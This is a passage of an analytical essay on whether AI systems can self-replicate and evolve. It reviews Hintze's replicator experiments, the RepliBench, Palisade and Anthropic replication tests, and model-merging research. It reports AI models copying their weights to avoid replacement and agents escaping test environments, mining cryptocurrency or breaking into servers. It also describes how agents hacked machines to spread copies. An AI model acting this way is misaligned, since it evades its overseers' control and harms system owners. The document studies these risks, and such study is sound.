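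The population had 100 places, and each organism received 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. Training used part of this budget, and each offspring took another 1 trillion operations. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 organisms at random without scoring them, so this was natural selection.

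Copy fidelity rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations, through two mutations. The first enlarged the network slightly. This raised the computation needed for training to 18.5 trillion operations and so reduced the number of offspring to 21, but 12 of these were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second mutation made the network learn faster, and 21 of that mutant's 25 offspring were exact copies. All 88 organisms that could reproduce in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

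The population might easily have died out before it improved. In the first three generations after the ancestor's, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce. The experiment was a single run, so it shows that selection can improve such replicators, but not how reliably.

An earlier run failed because Hintze selected for speed alone. A program chose parents in proportion to how quickly they trained, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that had destroyed its settings, and so barely trained, filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population went extinct in generation 18. Under natural selection this mutant would have disappeared at once, since it left no working offspring. Talk of "millisecond evolution" relies on the same wrong measure, cycle time.

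### What adapts and what drifts

Following a population for hundreds of generations takes a lot of computation, so Hintze next bred single lineages. At each step, a program tested several children and continued the lineage from one of the best.

One lineage had to play a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The agent's sensors have a blind spot, so it can't always tell a small block from a large one in a single look and must remember what it saw. A table of 64 letters in the genome determined how the agent moved and what it remembered. The ancestor handled 47.5 per cent of the test cases correctly, and no table that doesn't use memory can exceed 77.5 per cent. The lineage passed 77.5 per cent within 8 steps and reached a perfect score at step 107, after about 2,140 tables.

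Adaptation was this fast because the genome contained code that directed mutations to the table. During training, this code replaced about one letter in 16 in the table with a random one, so each child's table differed from its parent's in about four places, while the copying code stayed mostly intact. A search that mutated the table in the same way without a language model improved about as quickly. The result shows that a reproducing model can carry an adaptation and pass it on, but the model did not make the search more efficient.

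Everything that selection did not act on decayed. In a lineage that carried 100 questions with their answers, 26 of the lines mutated over 300 steps, and the model then answered 84 of the questions correctly. Another lineage carried a short story, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Even the copying machinery deteriorated in the lineage that learned to catch blocks, because selection acted only on the game score. One mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and a later one left the mutation code unable to write three of its twelve letters.

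The lineage with the story was selected for copying accurately and with few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. In the process, it lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates different places in a text to one another. A simple table of which character belongs in each position is enough to output a genome. Like Tierra's parasites, the lineage reduced the resources needed to copy it by discarding abilities, including the one real language models depend on most.

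### Mutating the weights directly

Training a new network for every child is slow, so Hintze also tried making the weights the genome. These networks output the text of a program that copies their weights file, with small random changes, and contains a table for the block game. A mistake in this text affects at most one organism and its child's weights, because the child produces its own text from the weights it inherited.

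Each network had 10,761 weights. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 networks at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one weight changed per child on average, while at the lowest, only about one child in 30 differed from its parent.

None of the mutation rates worked well. The average score in the block game rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent, and the best population reached 77 per cent. At the highest rate, 75 populations died out through mutational meltdown, half of them within about 1,300 generations. About 70 per cent of the text is copying code, so most mutations that change the text damage the organism's ability to reproduce.

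Another 12 populations at the highest rate independently evolved a way to switch off their own mutation. In each, changes to two characters commented out the rest of the line that mutates the weights. Networks with these changes copied themselves perfectly and took over because none of their children died from a new mutation. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which unchanged copies had a fitness of zero, to prevent such takeovers. All 80 died out.

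Harris's locked copies reach the highest possible fitness, but his model leaves out drift. Hintze's populations were small, and exact copying took over long before a good controller evolved.

These networks are tiny, and larger ones may tolerate random changes better. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Noisy versions of larger models more often beat the original on a given task, although they usually did worse on other tasks. Combining the best versions' answers by vote often matched the performance of standard training methods.

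Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt that the noise finds better weights. They added random shifts to the model's output scores instead of its weights. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well, so the gains may come from trying varied answers, selecting and voting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more direct test on school mathematics problems. For each of 18 models, the researchers took the best 20 of 300 noisy versions and retested them on new problems. On average, only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original, and for six models none did.

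The dispute is about whether random changes improve large models. For reproduction, it matters more whether the changed models still work. Many of them evidently did, so meltdown might be slower in a large model. But none of them had to output a long program without a fatal mistake, and switching mutation off would still be an advantage as long as some mutations were harmful.

### Teaching a child

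A large model can't write out everything it has learned as a genome. Qwen3-0.6B, the ancestor model in this experiment by Hintze, is small by current standards, with 0.6 billion weights, but its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model doesn't store that text word for word, so a child has to learn from text its parent generates.

The genome was now a 14,258-byte program that sampled text from the parent and used it to train a new network, the child, from random weights. The child learned to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the sampled text alone. It also trained on the genome from time to time.

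Hintze measured the child's abilities as a share of its parent's margin over chance:

recovery = (child's score − chance) ÷ (parent's score − chance)

On a test with four choices per question, for example, guessing scores 25 per cent. If the parent scores 65 per cent and the child 45, they are 40 and 20 points above guessing, so recovery is 20/40, or one half.

The child trained on 2 billion tokens copied the genome well. Of the 16 genomes it emitted, 13 worked and 11 were exact copies. But it recovered only 36 per cent of its parent's margin, averaged over seven tests. It kept 78 per cent of the margin on school science questions that came with a supporting passage, 12 per cent on a test of common-sense reasoning, and none on the hardest science questions. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with the parent's 79, and was more likely to be correct on those its parent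 answered with the most confidence.

Hintze estimates that 10 billion tokens would give the child about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge. This roughly fits the curve for factual questions, but the best-fitting curve for the seven tests levels off at around 41 per cent. A straight line fits the data from those tests equally well. The experiment is too short to show how closely a child could match its parent through teaching.

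One child's genome was used to train a grandchild, but on only 100 million tokens, and the grandchild had no working offspring. If fitness means having offspring that can themselves reproduce, the experiment shows that a real language model can pass on its genome, but not that it can start a lasting lineage.

Further generations would probably lose more. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises two studies of models trained repeatedly on model output. Shumailov and colleagues found that rare content disappears from such models, while Alemohammad and colleagues found that quality or diversity declines unless enough fresh real data enters in each generation. The loss resembles genetic drift. If a parent model produces a fact once in a billion tokens on average, a sample of 2 billion tokens has about a 14 per cent chance of omitting it, and later generations can't recover a fact that none of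 their ancestors passed on.

The loss can be avoided or reduced. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms that models degrade when each generation's output replaces the original data, but finds that they don't when the output is added to that data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reduces the damage by changing what the training rewards. A replicator could use a better training method, but to keep the original data it would have to carry it along or fetch it again.

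Training on a parent's output can also transmit traits that the text doesn't mention, which researchers call subliminal learning. In experiments, a model told to be obsessed with cats generated number sequences, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, training by other methods may not pass on traits in this way.

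### Too small to write a replicator, too large to rebuild

Hintze's results include no model that is both able to write a working replicator and small enough to rebuild on one chip in a few days. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Training a child of Qwen3-0.6B on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a high-end Nvidia chip. If training time per token grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same training would take about 90 days for a model with 27 billion weights, even if the chip had enough memory. A larger model would probably also need more text to acquire the same share of its parent's knowledge.

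This is only a partial barrier, because a replicator doesn't have to write its genome from scratch. Qwen3-0.6B couldn't have written its own genome, but it reproduced it after Hintze fine-tuned the model to do so. A person or a larger model can design the first genome, and small models can then copy it and evolve. For now, the gap does rule out a lineage that takes little compute to rebuild and can also redesign its own method of reproduction.

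Hintze calculates that training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card, or 16 days on 100 cards. At the rental prices he gives, one generation would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000, which a company could afford but is far beyond a hobbyist's means.

Hintze is more worried about tiny replicators. He thinks one selected to exploit a security weakness, instead of to catch blocks, is already feasible. His experiments give some support to this, since a lineage found a perfect controller in 1.25 hours on one chip. But that lineage had a program to score every candidate and a box that gave each one a place to run, which a replicator loose on a network would lack.

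### Copying the weights, then changing them

Hintze thinks the most promising untested route is to copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on a text that is also inherited and varied. Copying the weights would preserve the parent's capabilities and take almost no computation. Mutations would change the training text, so they would be less likely to break the copying mechanism, as in the block game, where mutations were confined to the table.

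*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) tests part of this idea. In its system, SEAL, a model writes its own fine-tuning data, and the system rewards data that improve the model. Evaluating each set of data takes 30 to 45 seconds. With successive updates, the model gradually gets worse at earlier tasks. Over many generations, a lineage might forget whatever selection doesn't maintain, much as Hintze's lineages lost their facts.

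There is also reason to expect such a lineage to stop changing, because fine-tuning takes time and sometimes does harm, so a copy that skips it reproduces faster and more reliably. Variation would last only if fine-tuning brought improvements often enough to outweigh the delay and the harm, as it might in an environment that kept changing.

Hintze calls this route "Lamarckian self-modification", after Lamarck, who held that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire, and he doesn't count it as Darwinian evolution. It would still qualify under Lewontin's conditions, which don't depend on whether inherited changes come from copying errors or learning.

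Researchers have already bred populations of real language models by merging and mutating their weights. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, started with ten versions of a 2-billion-weight model, each fine-tuned for a different field. Two parents with weights w₁ and w₂ and test scores f₁ and f₂ produce the child

w = (f₁w₁ + f₂w₂) ÷ (f₁ + f₂)

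The child is a weighted average of its parents, closer to the better one. Averaging works only because all ten versions descend from one model, so their weights correspond. Averaging alone would make the population increasingly uniform, so the system also adds random noise to some weights. It then keeps the best scorers and fills the remaining places by a random draw that favours high scores. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose by up to 54.8 per cent over the best original model.

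Other systems vary this method. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) evolves the points at which it divides models for merging, and changes the goal to keep the population diverse. *EvoGM* (2026) uses the best merged models of one round as the parents of the next. Testing the offspring takes most of the computation, according to *Model Merging* (2026), so the populations are small. *MERGE³* (2025), for example, uses 25 models for seven rounds.

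A related method, evolution strategies, keeps one model rather than a population. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, it makes noisy copies of the model, scores them, moves the original's weights towards the noise that scored well, and discards the copies. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied this to models with billions of weights and found that 30 copies per step were enough, although researchers had assumed that thousands were necessary.

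All of these systems are forms of breeding. They show that useful differences in the weights of real language models can be inherited, which Hintze's tiny networks could not show. In each, a separate program copies the models, so the models cannot break their own reproduction or switch off their own mutation.

People also copy and fine-tune models on a much larger scale, without a program controlling the process. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, only two had offspring of their own.

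Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions, such as their licences, languages and tasks, rather than their weights. Members of a family resembled one another more than randomly paired models did, as heredity requires. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, because developers tend to make the same kinds of change, such as dropping support for languages other than English. This variation is fast and has a direction, which makes it more like the designed descendants in Lo and Zhao's model than like copying errors. The models also reproduce only when people download them, fine-tune them and upload the results.

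## Tests and field observations of copying in current AI systems

Researchers have also tested whether AI models can copy themselves without people doing the downloading and uploading. They give a model some tools and an instruction, then check whether it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine.

Almost all of these copies are exact, so a population of them can grow as long as it has new machines to run on, but it can't adapt. The tests therefore measure copying, the first of the six requirements, and provide little evidence about variation or selection. One experiment at Anthropic comes closer to inheritance with change, because each agent left notes for the next.

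### Testing the steps and testing the sequence

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues for the separate steps of replication. The tests cover four areas: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting the model's weights, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and gave them to five leading models.

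The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. A real replicator could also try again, but only if it didn't lose the machine it was running on when it failed.

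The models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to pass the identity checks some companies require and to set up copies that would keep running. Where possible, the tests used simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies.

According to AISI, a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each of them might still fail at the whole sequence. For example, if each of ten steps independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all ten succeed in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

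Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had instead tested the whole sequence under easy conditions. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself, a 'red line' that researchers are terrified* describes their first experiment, with one model from Meta and one from Alibaba. In ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate working copy 50 per cent of the time and Alibaba's 90 per cent. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and supplied the software that let them act on the computer. The models still had to solve some problems on their own, such as missing files and conflicting programs.

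In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged how well 19 studies support various claims about dangerous AI abilities. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", their lowest grade, because the two replication studies they examined, from Fudan and AISI, had opposite results.

This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the tests differed. The Fudan researchers tested whether a model can copy itself when it already has a suitable machine, while AISI also tested whether a model can get a machine and keep it, so a model can pass the first test and fail the second. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its rating doesn't reflect the 2026 tests.

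### Copies that make further copies

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test in which agents also had to get into the target machine. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told each agent to break into a second computer, copy a model's weights and agent software to it, and start the new copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request. The main results were:

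| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

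Air and colleagues left out runs in which the model refused, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. This matters most for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

The highest success rate, 81 per cent, is for Claude Opus 4.6 copying the weights of a Qwen model, which isn't self-replication. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the agents copied Qwen's. Any copy Opus 4.6 makes is a Qwen model, which has a much lower success rate of its own. The rise from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, released nine months later, shows a large improvement in the skills that copying requires, though neither model reproduced itself.

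The Qwen models copied themselves, and some of the copies made further copies. In one set of runs, Air and colleagues saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, restarted it and gave it a new target. It succeeded in 9 per cent of these runs, and copies from the next stage succeeded in 6 per cent. This decline may have occurred because the targets differed from stage to stage, or because earlier agents had left some machines in a poor state. It was not a buildup of copying errors like the one in Muller's ratchet, since the copies had the same weights as the original.

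Whether a population would grow depends on how many attempts each copy gets, as well as on these success rates. Each copy must leave more than one working copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. That would take about 12 attempts at a success rate of 9 per cent, and four at 33 per cent. Nobody has measured how many attempts a copy would get on real networks, where suitable machines are scarce and their owners may notice an intruder.

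In the most striking run, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a model that fits on one high-end chip, on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the researchers ended it after the third copy. Each agent passed on the original instruction unchanged along with the weights.

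The researchers made the task easier in several ways. They deliberately left a weakness in each target for the agent to find, they added no defences, and nobody tried to stop the agents. Every machine had a chip powerful enough to run the model. The next target always appeared under the same name, so the agents didn't have to search the internet for one.

In a few runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. The shortcut is sensible, but it would interfere with evolution. If a model's weights had changed in some useful way, offspring set up from the public file would have the original weights, without the improvement. Downloading would also keep harmful changes from being passed on, like a backup that stops Muller's ratchet. The population would then depend on the people who keep the file available.

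### Doubts about the Palisade test

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought the experiment resembled automated cyber intrusion more than "machine life". He told Live Science that the agents had carried out a series of fairly standard attack steps (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached" and thought the new part was how quickly success rates had risen.

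The comparison with a worm is fair, but it doesn't count against replication, since worms copy themselves and so did Qwen. It would count against a claim that the agents evolved, but Air and colleagues don't make that claim.

A more practical objection is that the model files are large. Casanova-Mazet put the weights file in the test at about 119 gigabytes, and the experts argued that moving so much data through a monitored company network would attract attention. Watkins added that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. This is a good reason to doubt that the largest models could spread unnoticed, but it is a weaker objection for Qwen3.6-27B, which has less than a quarter as many weights as the 119-gigabyte model and was better at copying itself.

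The agents in the test also had orders to replicate, but there is some evidence that models try to do so without an explicit order. Air and colleagues cite work by Meinke and colleagues from 2024, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that developers would replace them. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine), who found in 2025 that over half of the models they tested attempted replication when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In both cases, the researchers had created the situation.

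AI companies have reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated the ability to self-replicate as a reason for stricter safeguards, but has since removed it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

### Small models on cheap devices

If model size is the main obstacle, smaller models on more common hardware might avoid it. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported experiments on this idea in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and the cheap boxes that connect televisions to the internet.

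One experiment tested whether a small model can set up the software it needs on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The nine types included Apple computers, a PC with a high-end graphics card and one of Google's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

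In another experiment, the researchers used 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma4-26B, a model with 26 billion weights, so they split it across all 15. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes over 20 minutes.

The copying test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, directed an agent that moved from one machine to the next and got a model running on each. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other downloadable models in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Zhou and Freeman say that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can do it too.

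But GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server, because its 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte. It installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each machine it reached. GLM-5.2 therefore left no copies of itself, and the Llama models did none of the copying. The researchers worry about a replicator with no central point to switch off, but in this test, switching off GLM-5.2's server would have ended the spread.

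Zhou and Freeman had also removed some of the security obstacles an agent might meet. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that they regard the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had designed the setup to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections.

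Kurtzer is right that no model in the test copied itself. His complaint about the setup is less convincing. Most of the downloadable models failed in the same setup where GLM-5.2 succeeded, so the test does measure a difference in ability. It can't show how any of them would perform against machines with ordinary protection.

Together, the three experiments show that some models can carry out the whole sequence, but the ones that fit on cheap devices can't yet do so reliably. There is a similar gap in Hintze's work on models that train their own offspring.

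Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate, and they say small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware, the projection applies to models with around 30 billion weights and is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

The researchers call their date a rough estimate, and there are two reasons to be careful with it. A small model could match GLM-5.2's overall score and still be worse at the long, many-step tasks that replication requires. And a model with 30 billion weights would still need a group of TV boxes, which would cause delays.

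Because of those delays, Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such replicators to double in days rather than milliseconds. According to Tom's Hardware, they estimate that setting up the software at the TV boxes' speed would take Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours and Gemma4-26B 71 to 150 hours. Ordinary malware can be running on a new machine within seconds.

The researchers also estimated how much computing power a large population of copies could have. They based the estimate on Kimwolf, a network that had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. If every 15 devices ran one copy of Gemma4-26B, a network of that size would run about 133,000 copies. Their combined computing power would be roughly that of 40 high-end Nvidia chips.

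Tom's Hardware was unimpressed, calculating that a single agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices. That overstates the difficulty, because the number of agents would grow as they spread. The comparison with 40 chips is more informative. The network would be a poor supercomputer, but as an evolving population it would be large enough for selection to act on very small differences between its members, if there were any.

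### Notes that agents leave for their successors

Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, describes one Anthropic result that does involve change from one generation to the next. When Qwen3.5-9B passed notes from each generation to the following one, its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.

The weights did not change, so whatever the later agents gained must have been in the notes. This is the kind of inherited learning that Lo and Zhao modelled.

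It doesn't yet amount to evolution by natural selection, which would require agents with better notes to leave more offspring than agents with worse ones. The report describes no such competition. Heredity also requires each agent's notes to resemble its parent's notes more than they resemble other agents' notes, and a higher success rate doesn't show that. If all the lineages learned the same few facts about the hardware, their notes would converge, and there would soon be little variation for selection to act on.

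Still, this is the easiest way for an AI replicator to inherit something other than an exact copy. Notes are small and simple to change, and a bad note is less likely to be fatal than a damaged copying program because the model can ignore it. An experiment that combined the Palisade chain with such notes and tracked which lineages spread could test copying, variation and selection together.

### No lasting population outside the tests

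Nobody has reported a population of AI systems that sustains itself outside a test. Anthropic says no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Anthropic also hasn't publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading among real consumer devices, according to Centrum.cz. A team that published work on an adaptive AI worm in June 2026 kept it inside an isolated network.

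However, AI agents have left the environments they were meant to stay in. In a December 2025 report mentioned by Live Science, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and used computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian article based on reporting by the news site TechCrunch, says that engineers have so far contained such incidents by switching the models off.

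That works as long as every copy depends on machines the engineers control. To continue elsewhere, an agent would need lasting access to powerful servers. Renting them requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, and the models struggled with this step in AISI's tests. An agent that stole access wouldn't have to pay, but the server's owner could cut it off at any time.

Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already built to run powerful models. Inside an AI company, the chips, software and weights are already in place, so an agent there could skip most of the steps that made the Palisade and Anthropic tests difficult. None of the tests described here took place in such an environment, so they may underestimate how easily a company's own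 model could copy itself.

A few hidden copies could go unnoticed, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that none exist. A large and growing population would be harder to miss, because each new host would have to receive several gigabytes of weights. Zhou and Freeman list transfers of this size among the signs people could use to detect a replicator.

### Families of models that people copy

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced the family trees of models on Hugging Face. Unlike the copies in the replication tests, these models differ from their parents, and some of their traits change in a consistent direction. Licences tend to become more permissive from parent to offspring, often in conflict with the parent's terms. Descriptions become shorter and rely more on templates. Biologists would not call these changes drift, because drift has no consistent direction.

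The direction of change could have two causes, which the Price equation separates. Models with permissive licences might have more offspring, which would be selection. Or developers might choose a more permissive licence each time they publish a new version, whether or not it leads to more offspring. Laufer and his colleagues measured changes from parent to offspring, which are evidence of the second cause. To estimate selection, researchers would have to check whether models with a given trait leave more descendants than comparable models without it.

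Even if they do, this is breeding on a huge scale, by thousands of breeders with different goals. It meets the requirement of heritable variation much better than the replication tests do, but it fails the requirement those tests examine, because the models take no part in their own copying.

### Texts and personas

Text can also spread between AI systems without hardware of its own, as the self-replicating prompts of Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues do. In a 2024 demonstration by Cohen and colleagues, a prompt spread through a network of applications built on language models. Air and colleagues cite this demonstration and treat it as a different threat from models that copy themselves, because the model weights don't move.

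This difference makes the text better suited to evolution. It is short and takes little computation to copy, and models create variation by paraphrasing what they read. Agents can also transmit a text exactly, as they did in the Palisade chain, where an instruction passed unchanged from machine to machine. But a text depends entirely on models that other people run, and it disappears if the companies running them filter it out.

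People can also spread such texts. In 2025, the writer Adele Lopez collected cases in which chatbots had taken on similar personas, often with a mystical tone. Some users posted prompts online meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. If a chatbot with the new persona then encourages its user to post more such prompts, the persona can reproduce through its users. Variants that people found more appealing would presumably spread further.

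The cases don't show how much of the resemblance was inherited. Many of the users were talking to the same model, which can produce similar personas in separate conversations without any prompt passing between them.

To measure heredity, researchers would need to know which conversation each prompt came from and check whether a persona resembles its source more closely than other personas produced by the same model. They would also need to count how many new conversations each variant leads to in order to measure selection. Neither the prompt experiments nor Lopez's collection includes these measurements, so it is unclear whether such personas form lineages that could evolve.

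## How long one generation takes

In the Palisade test, a chain of AI agents made three working copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. A generation of one millisecond would be more than three million times shorter. To judge whether any AI system could reproduce that fast, we need to know where the time goes. Generation time has four parts:

T = T_copy + T_build + T_test + T_select

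- T_copy is the time needed to move the genome to its new place.
- T_build is the time needed to turn the genome into a working system, for instance by starting a program, installing software or training a network.
- T_test is how long the system must run before its traits make a difference to its success.
- T_select is how long successful systems then wait for the memory, processor time or money they need to reproduce.

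If two stages overlap, the shared time counts only once. The longest stage largely determines the total. Suppose a model with 9 billion weights, stored in 4.5 gigabytes, copies itself to a TV box over a 100-megabit connection. The transfer takes six minutes, but by Zhou and Freeman's estimate, setting up the software at the box's speed takes at least 28 hours. Cutting the transfer to a millisecond would shorten the generation by only about 0.4 per cent. The forum writers who say that code spreads between machines in milliseconds count only T_copy.

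The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in January 2003, sent copies of itself much faster than it infected new machines. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte network packet, which a 100-megabit connection sends in about 32 microseconds. But the number of infected machines at first took about 8.5 seconds to double, because most packets went to addresses without a vulnerable machine.

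The table compares the replicators described so far. Its first two rows assume a processor that executes 3 billion simple instructions a second and needs 100 of them to simulate one Tierran instruction.

| Replicator | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra-sized program, alone on a processor | Executing 800 instructions to make a copy | 27 microseconds |
| The same program in a full memory | Taking turns with 374 others | 10 milliseconds |
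| Tiny language models learning the block game | Sampling, scoring and training offspring (107 steps in 1.25 hours) | 42 seconds |
| 4.5-gigabyte weights file | Only the transfer, at 100 megabits a second | 6 minutes |
| Palisade chain | Breaking in, copying the weights, starting the copy | 54 minutes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changing and testing an agent (80 in two weeks, if one at a time) | 4.2 hours |
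| Child taught by Qwen3-0.6B | Generating training text and learning from it on one H200 chip | 2 days |
| Replicators on cheap devices | Projected doubling of the population | Days |
| Claude Opus models | Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, three releases in nine months | 3 months |

Only the Tierra-sized programs come near a millisecond. The others are between 42,000 and several billion times slower.

The last row is reproduction only in a loose sense, because people still direct the making of each model. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that each version of Claude could one day build the next without human involvement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* adds that, in Anthropic's view, the pace would then depend almost entirely on the available computing power. This is consistent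 with the formula, because removing people shortens some stages and leaves the training and testing of the new model to take up most of the time.

### What fits into a millisecond

A 100-megabit connection carries 12,500 bytes in a millisecond, slightly less than the 14,258-byte genome of the taught child. In that time, light travels about 200 kilometres through an optical fibre, so no offspring can start farther away than that.

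For a language model, the tightest limit is the time it takes to produce tokens. To produce each one, a chip normally has to read all of the model's weights from memory. An H200 chip can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so a 4.5-gigabyte model needs about 0.94 milliseconds per token. In a one-millisecond generation, the model could produce only one token, which is not enough to write the command that copies a file.

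A small program could still copy such a model quickly within the chip's memory, without the model itself running. Each copy would take about two milliseconds to make. But the chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 31 copies would fill it, and each new copy would then have to replace an old one. The copies would also share the chip, so each would run more slowly than a single model would alone.

### What more machines can and can't speed up

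More hardware shortens generations when replicators are waiting in a queue. In a full Tierra memory, sharing one processor among 375 programs lengthens a generation from 27 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. Giving each program its own processor would remove the wait, but a program would not execute its 800 instructions any faster, because most of them depend on earlier ones.

Training has the same kind of limit. Hintze trained the taught child on 2.4 billion tokens in batches of 131,072, or about 18,300 batches, including a final phase in which the changes to the weights shrink. A thousand chips can divide up a batch, but the batches must run in order because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. Even if enough chips could process a batch in a millisecond, training would take 18 seconds. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, enlarging a batch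 adds little to what the model learns from it.

A full-scale training run is far larger. The original training of Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which Hintze also uses. Finishing it in a millisecond would take 130 billion chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, even if they shared the work perfectly.

Adding machines mainly increases the number of variants per generation. If a useful change appears in one offspring in a million, it will take about a thousand generations to appear in a population that produces a thousand offspring per generation, but usually only one or two in a population that produces a million.

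Adding machines helps less when improvement is gradual. If the offspring's scores follow a bell curve and only the best one reproduces, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. A hundred times as many machines therefore gives only about one and a half times as much progress per generation.

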